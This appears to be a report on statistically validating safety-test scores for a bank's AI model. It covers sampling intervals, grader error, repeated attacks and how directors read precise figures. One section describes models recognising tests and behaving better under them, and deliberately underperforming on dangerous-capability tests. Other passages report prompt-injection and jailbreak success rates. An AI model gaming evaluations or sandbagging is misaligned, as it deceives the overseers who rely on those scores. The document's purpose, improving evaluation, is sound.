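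Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in the definition of a model in its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027. The definition refers to methods that generate results, not only quantitative estimates, so it can cover an assistant that answers in sentences.

### Whether bank-style validation suits language models

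Many people in banking think SR 11-7, the old guidance on model risk, fitted language models badly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, describes it as built for deterministic statistical models, which always give the same output for the same input. The article argues that applying the guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty about compliance and slowed even careful projects.

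Language models are harder to validate than models that predict loan defaults. A default model might have 20 inputs, and a validator can ask the developer to justify each one. A language model has billions of internal numbers that nobody chose individually, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Reasonable people can also disagree about whether an answer was harmful, whereas a validator can check whether a borrower repaid. A validator who takes six months to review a language model may finish after the supplier has replaced it.

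According to a reply in the same article, it was right to remove a framework that didn't fit but risky to put nothing in its place, and examiners are likely to keep asking banks how they test, monitor and challenge their AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, similarly thinks examiners already have tools they can use. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance but says banks must still face its risks.

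Most of these objections concern the assistant and apply much less to the test. The test has a stated purpose, inputs that somebody chose for a reason, and a number as its output. A bank that can't explain why its assistant gave a particular answer can still explain why it picked the 1,000 conversations in the test. Validating the test will help directors decide how far to trust the score, though it won't make the assistant easier to understand.

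The objection is stronger for systems in which several AI agents work together. Each agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so a small mistake can grow along the way, according to American Banker. A bank could test every agent separately, get good scores for all of them, and still miss this kind of failure, so it would have to test the whole chain.

### Does the test measure the harm?

The first part of validation, conceptual soundness, covers what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A history exam that gives most of its marks for handwriting has poor construct validity, however carefully examiners mark it.

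In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, using a team of 29 expert reviewers. Many benchmarks set out to measure a concept with a vague or disputed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning the researchers used material that was easy to get. For example, a benchmark might take its questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners would have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score might not show how well a model handles harder ones.

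The review covered published benchmarks of every kind, so it can't show how good companies' private safety tests are. But private tests have had less outside criticism, and a team with a launch date is at least as tempted to choose a test because it's convenient. For example, a bank's testers might download a public list of chatbot attacks, most of which try to make the chatbot swear or explain how to pick a lock.

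Suppose 900 of the bank's 1,000 test conversations came from such a list, and only 100 tried to get another customer's details. If all three failures were among those 100, the assistant leaked data in 3% of those attempts, but the overall score would still be 0.3%. The testers could halve that score to 0.15% by adding 1,000 conversations that the assistant handles easily. A validator should therefore ask what harm the bank is worried about before looking at the score, and then count how many conversations could have revealed that harm.

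The FDIC also recommends sensitivity analysis, in which validators slightly change a model's inputs and measure how much the output changes. For a safety test, they could reword each attack, translate it, or spread it over ten messages instead of one. If the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 4% when the attacks are worded more politely, the original score reflected the testers' phrasing more than the assistant's safety.

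Some tests fail this part of validation altogether, as xAI's dishonesty benchmark did when the company used it to limit the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic set a better example by publishing its doubts about its DNA-screening test along with the result. A validator who can't replace a bad test can at least keep the launch decision from depending on it.

### Do the scores predict incidents?

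In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's forecasts with what happened during a period whose data the developers didn't use to build the model. To check a safety score this way, somebody has to turn the score into a forecast and write that forecast down before the launch.

The bank assumed about 2,000 attacks a year. If real attackers succeed as often as the testers did, six of those attacks would cause harm, or 1.5 in the first three months. The bank would learn little from finding none in that time, because there was a 22% chance of that even if the forecast was right. But if it finds six, the forecast was almost certainly wrong, since the chance of six or more would be under 0.5%. Either attacks are more common than the bank assumed, or real attackers are better than its testers. The bank can distinguish between these by estimating how many attacks it received, including the ones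 that failed.

Many incidents go unnoticed, which makes a test look better than it is. If the bank catches only half of the harmful conversations, a test that underestimates the failure rate by half will appear perfectly accurate. Validators should check how the bank finds incidents before they use the count to judge the test.

A test can still be useful if it predicts the wrong number but puts versions in the right order. The FDIC distinguishes between these two abilities and notes that they call for different statistical tests. A bank needs only the order to choose between two suppliers, but it needs the number to decide whether any assistant is safe enough. Showing that a test gets even the order right takes a lot of evidence. Nubank compared only four versions of its agent, and a worthless test would put four versions in the right order by chance one time in 24. Even an experienced developer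 can't assume that its tests get the order right, as the poor record of OpenAI's hard prompts shows.

When the test changes, a lower failure rate may not mean a safer assistant. Suppose last year's assistant failed 1.2% of last year's test, and this year's fails 0.6% of a new one. If last year's assistant fails only 0.2% of the new test, then the new test is much easier and the assistant has probably got worse, even though its failure rate halved. When banks adjust their models, the FDIC similarly recommends running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with the actual results.

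Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than it seems. The FDIC advises banks to compare a model with an alternative, but warns that a close match can give false comfort. If the bank and its consultant drew their attacks from the same public list, their scores would agree closely and their tests would miss the same weaknesses.

### Does the score survive an update?

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should validate any material change to a model and ensure that only approved people can alter its code. Most banks can't do this with a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier may change the model, its safety filters or its default settings, and the bank may not notice until the assistant starts giving different answers.

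A bank can ask its supplier for a version that won't change and for notice before that version is withdrawn. It should also keep a set of test conversations and repeat them after every known change, and on a schedule in case of changes it doesn't know about. Reading the answers that have changed is often more useful than comparing the two scores. With only three failures in the original test, the score could stay at 0.3% even if the assistant stopped leaking branch names and began leaking account histories.

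A bank also changes the system it tested when it rewrites its assistant's instructions to make the assistant friendlier or connects it to a new database, even if the supplier has changed nothing.

But if testers use the same conversations for years, the score can improve while safety doesn't. Each time the assistant fails one, an engineer adjusts its instructions to fix that failure, until the test consists almost entirely of problems the bank has already solved. The bank needs a second set of conversations that the engineers never see, and it has to replace some of those conversations from time to time.

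Validators can also learn from how often people overrule a model. The FDIC treats frequent overrides as a sign that the model needs work. Grader errors can change a small score a lot, so if staff who check the AI grader's marks reverse one in five, the bank should fix the grader before it argues about whether 0.3% is better than 0.4%.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that predicts loan defaults can't detect whether a validator or a loan officer is using it, so the 2011 guidance didn't need to consider whether a model would behave differently under examination. Some language models, however, can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Safety reports from 2026 describe models that write, while working through a task, that they are probably being tested, and some newer models have done so more often than their predecessors.

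Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. A language model can do the equivalent without being programmed to. Its training data includes a lot of text about AI testing, and it may have learned during training that good behaviour is rewarded in situations that look like tests.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of the bank's test conversations and behaves perfectly in all of them, but fails in 1.5% of the conversations it takes to be real. The test would report a failure rate of 0.3%, a fifth of the rate with real attackers. Running 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000 would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

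A model might also do worse on purpose in a dangerous-capability test so that its developers underestimate what it can do. This underestimate could be the more serious error for a developer, because a low score on such a test can lead to weaker safeguards.

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. A model can spot a test from details such as a customer called Test User, an account balance of exactly £1,000 and perfect spelling. Having the model continue recent real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, removes many of these clues, though the bank would need a lawful way to use its customers' messages. Testers can also run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. A big difference in the results would show that the score depends on what the model believes about its situation.

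Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, such as a remark that a customer seems fake. The absence of such remarks doesn't show that the model suspected nothing, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Until testers have better methods, directors should treat a good score as evidence of how the model behaves in tests, and rely more on what the company observes once the model is in use.

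### Scores the buyer cannot reproduce

A bank that buys an AI model usually gets safety scores with it. It can't repeat most of the tests, because the supplier keeps the prompts private and may have tested a version, or a combination of safeguards, that customers can't use. Some of this secrecy is justified. If MLCommons published its 12,000 test prompts, developers could train their models to pass them, and the grades would soon be worthless. But the secrecy also prevents buyers from checking whether a test is any good.

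The 2011 guidance addressed this by calling for evidence from the supplier and testing by the bank. The FDIC wanted banks to require suppliers to provide test results and a clear account of a product's limitations and of when using it might cause problems. A bank that couldn't see a product's inner workings should rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models, and monitor the product using the bank's own results. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text is less demanding, but its principles still apply when suppliers withhold code, data or methods.

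A supplier can reveal much about how it produced a safety score without publishing its prompts. It can state which version it tested and with what instructions, how many attempts it allowed an attacker, who marked the answers and by what rules, and which tests it ran but left out of its report. It can also show the buyer a few dozen sample prompts in confidence, or let an independent assessor rerun the test. A small bank has little power to demand any of this from a large AI developer, but several banks asking for the same thing would have more.

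If the supplier reports a failure rate of 0.1% and the bank's own test finds 0.3%, both may be right, because the two tests used different attacks. The bank should base its launch decision on its own figure and use the supplier's mainly to decide which products are worth testing.

The rules on suppliers may change soon. American regulators asked for comments on draft guidance in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the deadline in November.

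### What an auditor should ask

Under the 2011 guidance, internal auditors should check whether someone competent did the validation, whether that person was free to report bad news, and whether anything changed as a result. They shouldn't repeat the validation themselves. The official text no longer includes these checks, but banks and AI developers can still use them. An auditor can ask most of the following questions without technical training, as long as they also ask to see the records.

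| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
| What harm does this test measure, and how many of the test cases could reveal it? | "It's the industry standard." Other companies may be worried about different harms. |
| Who checked the test, and whom do they report to? | "The team that built it, because they know it best." They should explain the test, but someone else should judge it. |
| When did a validator's finding last delay or change a launch? | "They've never found anything serious." Either the tests are unusually good or the validators have no influence. |
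| May I see the failures, a sample of the passes, and a list of every test you ran? | "We only keep the final score." Nobody can check the marking, or find out whether the team dropped a test that went badly. |
| Is the version you tested the same as the one customers use? | "The supplier told us the update was minor." The supplier doesn't know how the bank uses the model. |
| What did you predict would happen after launch, and what did happen? | "There have been no incidents." This means little unless the company can show how it would have found one. |
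| How do you know that the model didn't recognise the test? | "It never mentioned it." A model can notice a test without writing so. |
| Which of these scores came from the supplier, and what did you test yourselves? | "It's all in the system card." The supplier tested a different system, with different instructions. |
| Has anyone used the system before validation was complete? | "Only temporarily." The auditor should ask who agreed to it, what restrictions applied, and on what date the permission ends. |

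## Working out how much a score can prove

Even if the bank's test measures the right harm and the assistant doesn't recognise it as a test, 1,000 conversations may be too few to show that the assistant is within its 0.5% limit. The score of 0.3% estimates the true failure rate, which is the share of conversations the assistant would fail if the bank could run endless similar hostile ones. The bank has seen only three failures, and the estimate's precision depends mainly on that number.

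### Three failures in 1,000

Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent of one another. The chance of exactly *k* failures in 1,000 conversations is

C(1000, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*)

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* conversations out of 1,000. If an assistant is exactly at the limit, with *p* = 0.5%, it has a 0.7% chance of no failures, 3.3% of one, 8.4% of two and 14.0% of three. These add up to 26%, so an assistant at the limit would score 0.3% or better in about a quarter of such tests.

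To find the range of plausible rates, the bank tries other values of *p*. Three or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time if *p* were 0.87%, and three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time if *p* were 0.06%. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, and the limit lies well inside it. If the bank calculated such an interval for every test it ran, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

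Many evaluators use a quicker formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting every score with its standard error, which for a pass-or-fail test is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For the assistant, this gives −0.04% to 0.64%, which includes impossible negative rates and puts the upper end too low. The method relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The bank has 1,000 items, but the same problem arises because there were only three failures.

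The first formula also gives the chance of each result under the bank's risk appetite clause:

| True failure rate | Green (up to 3 failures) | Amber (4 or 5) | Risk committee (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 0.3% | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 81% |

The test distinguishes very good assistants from bad ones quite well, but near the limit, where the committee most needs help, the colour depends largely on chance.

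### When a test finds no failures

If the assistant had passed all 1,000 conversations, its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean conversations, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

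The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers had no success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, so the test can't show whether one attack in 1,000 would work. Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but they also have a limit. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI's models answer about 100,000 real conversations and calculated that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The test could easily have missed much rarer failures.

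The bank can also use its limit to calculate how large the test must be. It only needs to know whether the rate is too high, so it can put the whole 5% chance of error on the high side.

| Failures found | Conversations needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 |
| 1 | About 950 |
| 2 | About 1,260 |
| 3 | About 1,550 |
| 5 | About 2,100 |

After finding three failures in 1,000 conversations, the bank could run another 550, but an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.3% has only a 19% chance of completing them without a failure. The bank should choose the number of conversations before it starts, because adding more until the results reach some row of the table gives the assistant several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

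A good assistant can also fail because the test is too small. With 1,000 conversations, the bank could be 95% confident of meeting the limit only if it found no more than one failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass that test only 20% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the bank would need more than 6,000 conversations. Simulating that many is feasible, since Nubank ran more than 16,000, but people can't easily mark them all.

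### Correcting for the grader

An AI model will probably do most of the marking, and it will make mistakes in both directions. If the bank knows how often, it can correct the score with a formula that researchers first developed for medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

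The catch rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose the bank's grader flagged the three conversations and has a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 0.1%. The corrected failure rate is (0.3% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.25%. On average, 1,000 conversations would contain 2.5 real failures. The grader would catch two of them and add one false flag, for three flags in total.

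If the grader wrongly flags 0.3% of good answers, the corrected rate is zero. The grader would flag about three conversations in 1,000 even if the assistant never failed, so the whole score could be grader error. If the grader never flags a good answer, the corrected rate is 0.38%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected scores overstate the true failure rate when it is below a certain point and understate it when it is above. If a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses, that point is about 0.5%, where the two kinds of error cancel out. An assistant that failed 2% of the time would score 1.7%, while one that failed 0.1% of the time would score 0.18%.

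A person can identify the false flags by reading the three flagged conversations, which takes a few minutes. The missed failures are much harder to find because the 997 passes probably include at most one or two.

The bank also has to measure the grader's error rates, which it can do by comparing the grader's marks with people's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used this kind of correction. Its grader, GPT-5.4, wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, which gives an exact interval of about 0.7% to 9% for that error rate. This is precise enough for counting something common, but the bank has to tell a false-flag rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 good answers, checked by people, with no false flags.

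Suppose the bank settles for less and checks the grader on 1,000 good answers, finding one false flag, and on 100 known failures, of which the grader catches 80. Lee and colleagues' formula combines the uncertainty from the test with the uncertainty about the grader, and gives the corrected rate of 0.25% a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. They suggest starting with a small trial and then labelling more of whichever kind of answer would narrow the interval most. For the bank, that means almost entirely good answers, because nearly all the answers in its test are good.

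The correction doesn't work well with a poor grader. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a grader caught 30% of failures and wrongly flagged 25% of good answers, the bank would divide by the difference, 0.05, which multiplies any error in the numerator by 20. The bank also can't assume that last year's correction fits a new version of the assistant, because the grader may make different mistakes on answers written in a different style.

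### How much the grader's instructions matter

A bank can change its score by rewording the grader's instructions, even if it keeps the same grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. One AI grader then marked all the answers under 12 sets of instructions, which defined harm the same way but differed in wording and sometimes in procedure. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points, but was only 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

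Most of this variation came from the wording. Whether the instructions called the grader a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist" mattered much more than whether they told it to check an answer claim by claim or judge it as a whole. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every wording, but some in the middle often swapped. Zhang had no human grades to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was right.

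Running the same grader again would not reveal this problem. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests graders on tasks where an AI agent uses software tools. In its tests, changing the randomness of one grader's output moved the results by at most 0.6 percentage points. Changing the format of the grader's instructions moved them by more than 5 points in one combination of grader and model, though the effect differed in others. A bank should settle on the grader's instructions before testing, and grade at least a sample of conversations with two or three other wordings. If a different wording raises the count of failures from three to nine, the wording matters more than the sampling error.

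### Tests that resemble one another

The exact interval assumes 1,000 independent conversations, but testers often write a few attacks and reword each one many times. If the bank's 1,000 conversations are ten versions each of 100 attacks, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the bank has only 100 independent observations. A perfect score would then show only that the rate is below about 3%.

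Most related questions overlap less than that, but the effect can still be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The bank should report the number of distinct attacks alongside the number of conversations, and say whether its three failures came from three attacks or one.

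Repeating each attack doesn't solve this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers, which vary between runs, from the noise in the choice of questions. The bank can reduce the noise in the answers by repeating each attack, but it can reduce the noise in the choice of attacks only by writing more of them. Ten runs of 1,000 attacks produce 10,000 answers but still cover only 1,000 attacks.

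*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the American standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs may be enough for an engineer who wants to know how the assistant handles these particular 1,000 attacks. Directors want to know about attacks that nobody at the bank has written, so they need the wider interval.

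Running the same test repeatedly shows how much its results can vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different outcomes on different runs, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. Even at the least random setting, the outcomes for 5% to 12% of requests changed, partly because the grader was inconsistent. Most banks would use much larger models, for which these percentages may not hold.

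This randomness becomes a bigger problem when a team can choose which run to report. An assistant exactly at the 0.5% limit has a 26% chance of scoring 0.3% or lower in one test of 1,000 new conversations. If the team runs five such tests and reports the best, the chance rises to 78%. Combining all five tests gives a more accurate estimate, typically about 25 failures in 5,000 conversations. The same bias can arise by accident when a team tests five nearly identical versions of an assistant and launches the one with the lowest score.

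Comparing two versions on the same attacks cancels out some of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that this can reveal differences several times smaller than separate tests can. If two versions failed three and six times in separate tests of 1,000 conversations each, the gap would be only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

### Attackers who try again

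A test that allows one attempt per attack understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt on the assistant independently has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 26% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older Anthropic model: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given rates of 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some attacks probably had almost no chance of working however often the attacker repeated them, while others soon worked. The bank therefore can't reliably calculate the 100-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate, and has to measure it.

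Even an unskilled attacker can benefit from repeating a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. An attacker could use a program to ask a bank's assistant the same question 10,000 times, though few people would do so by hand.

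The bank can change this part of the risk without modifying the model. If it locks an account after five suspicious attempts, an attacker with one account and a 0.3% chance per attempt has about a 1.5% chance of success.

### From the test to a year of use

To estimate the harm in a year, the bank multiplies three numbers:

harmful conversations = conversations a year × share that are hostile × failure rate in hostile conversations

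If 1% of the 2 million conversations are hostile, a 0.3% failure rate among those 20,000 gives 60 harmful conversations. The ends of the exact interval give a range of about 12 to 175. That range covers only the sampling error in the test.

The 1% is an assumption, ten times the share that the bank used to justify its limit.

| Share of conversations that are hostile | Hostile conversations a year | Expected harmful conversations | Range from sampling error alone |
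|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 6 | 1 to 17 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 60 | 12 to 175 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 300 | 60 to 870 |

The top of the sampling range is about 14 times the bottom. Raising the hostile share from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the estimate by 50. If directors can accept 10 harmful conversations a year, the assistant is probably acceptable in the first row and clearly unacceptable in the other two, even though the test result is the same in all three.

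The bank would therefore learn more from finding out who uses the assistant than from running another thousand attacks. Suppose it opens the assistant to a small group of customers, and staff read 1,000 of their conversations, chosen at random. If 10 are hostile, the hostile share of the group's conversations is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, a much narrower range than the one in the table. That share may still rise after the full launch, once criminals have heard of the assistant.

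The calculation also leaves out the other 1.98 million conversations. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 ended in harm, that would add 198 cases a year, more than three times the 60 from attacks. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the bank would need to test about 30,000 ordinary conversations and find no failures.

Developers can compare their forecasts with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with new models, and were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system, and estimated that without those differences their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also found that failure rates often varied more during a single release than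 between releases, so a correct forecast can go out of date.

A bank without past conversations of its own could start from public ones. Sheahan and Carroll used chats volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, and their predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were far larger for failures involving tool use or long tasks, so this method would work better for an assistant that only answers questions than for one that looks up accounts.

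Ordinary sampling usually misses the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Angell and colleagues get around this by altering a model's internal workings so that harmful answers become more common. They sample from the altered model, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer in proportion to how much the alteration raised its probability. An answer made 1,000 times likelier counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

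Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They repeatedly check half-written answers and use more of their computing power to continue those that seem to be heading towards harm. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents its model would have to ask the supplier to run them.

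A third approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question in a small test was to produce dangerous information, such as how to make a toxic chemical. They fitted a line through the ten most dangerous questions and extended it to predict the worst question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such a forecast could warn a developer of a problem its test missed, but it is too rough to show that a model is just inside a limit.

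### Severe failures inside an average

An overall score can be fairly precise while the rate of the worst kind of failure is almost unknown. Suppose the bank's 1,000 conversations cover 20 kinds of attack, with 50 conversations each, and the assistant passes all 50 in which the user tries to get another customer's details. The true failure rate for that attack could still be almost 6%. Similarly, no model in Zhang's experiment gave an answer that the grader marked as harassment, but each model had answered only 25 harassment requests, so its true rate could have been as high as 11%.

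The bank can avoid this by splitting its test by severity. If the board wants 95% confidence that fewer than one disclosure attack in 1,000 succeeds, the bank needs to run about 3,000 of those attacks and have none succeed. It can use far fewer conversations to check whether users can make the assistant swear. The risk committee should see the two results separately, because a weighted average would require someone to decide how many swear words are as bad as one leaked address.

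### How many digits to report

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports. In a draft guide to AI testing, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores, according to Executive Gov. The bank can do the same and remove digits that carry no information.

| Figure | Too exact | Better |
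|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0.300% | 3 failures in 1,000 conversations |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.30% | 0.3%, with a range of 0.06% to 0.9% |
| Rate if there had been no failures | 0.0% | Below about 0.3% |
| Rate corrected for grader error | 0.2503% | Between zero and 0.4%, before sampling error |
| Share of conversations that are hostile | 1.0% | Assumed to be 1%, but could be 0.1% or 5% |
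| Harmful conversations a year | 60 | Anything from a few to several hundred |

The counts are worth reporting in full because anyone can use them to recalculate the rate and its interval. The bank would need about 1.2 million independent conversations for a standard error small enough to justify writing the rate as 0.30% instead of 0.3%. The second decimal place in a published figure such as Fable 5.1's 5.33% helps readers check that two documents refer to the same result, but they would learn little about the model from that digit without about 20 million independent prompts.

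## How directors read precise numbers

Experiments suggest that people take extra digits as a sign that the source knows the subject. Psychologists have tested this kind of effect on volunteers, students, auditors and national security officials, but only occasionally on company directors. No published experiment seems to have tested how directors read an AI safety score, so any claim about how a risk committee would read "0.3%" is partly a guess based on other people's behaviour.

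### Precision as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published two experiments with volunteers on precision in 2014. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes the first, in which volunteers read answers that others had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were whole numbers, such as 21 miles, and others had two decimal places, such as 20.85 miles. The volunteers judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident.

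According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants in the second experiment played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. Audience members suggested prices, some round ($60) and some not ($63). When the participants chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had avoided round numbers.

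Directors have some reason to prefer precise numbers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the number of figures was informative even when people had also stated their confidence. Someone who says a meeting lasted 47 minutes has probably looked at a clock. But a spreadsheet will turn 3 failures in 1,000 conversations into 0.300% whatever the quality of the test, so a director who takes the extra digits in a board paper as a sign of accuracy can be misled.

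Some people react in the opposite way. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, participants who did poorly on a test of reflective thinking saw a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. The study varied how confident the forecasters said they were, not how many decimal places they used, but it suggests that a sceptical risk committee could think less of a manager who reports 0.300%.

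### Ranges and caveats

The evidence suggests that managers needn't leave the range out of a board paper for fear of looking unsure. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who received numerical advice with or without a confidence interval. In 11 of the 12, people were more inclined to follow the advice when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. An earlier set of 11 studies, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability.

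A verbal caveat can reduce trust in a number more than a numerical range does. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested several ways of expressing uncertainty on 5,780 members of the public. In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. In the unemployment example, one group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat.

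The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 could have been chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four such experiments, numerical ranges did reduce trust a little, but verbal caveats reduced it more than three times as much. They also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered it slightly less certain than did readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it just as much.

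Two other results are less encouraging for people who write board papers. In the first, halving or doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain readers thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people may not know whether a range is wide unless they have something to compare it with. A director who sees "0.3% (0.06% to 0.9%)" could therefore notice the range but miss that it extends well past the 0.5% limit. The board paper should point this out in a sentence. In the second, people who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the number was as certain as people who read "116,000" did, so adding "estimated" to a safety score probably won't make directors see it as less certain.

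### Words instead of numbers

A bank could avoid false precision by calling harmful output "unlikely" instead of giving a number, but readers disagree about what such words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, attaches a probability range to each of its terms, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they understood "very likely" as less certain than it was meant to be.

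Readers understood probability terms better when they saw the numerical range next to the word. Budescu (2016) recommended this format to the IPCC, and suggested letting authors narrow the range when their evidence was good enough. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about how people understand each term. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones then used by the IPCC and the American and British intelligence services.

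Even a good verbal scale is too coarse for AI failure rates. Most people would call both a 1% and a 0.01% chance of failure "very unlikely", but over the assistant's 2 million conversations a year, a 1% rate means 20,000 failures and a 0.01% rate means 200.

Vague words have also misled governments. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The reviewing officers thought the chance of success was about 30%, but their report called it "fair", which its readers took as encouragement. The landing failed within three days. Friedman (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, quotes an account of General Gray, who led the review and was still troubled 16 years later that he had not insisted on figures. Friedman's team also rounded probabilities from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament into the broad categories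 that words can express, and found that this made the forecasts less accurate.

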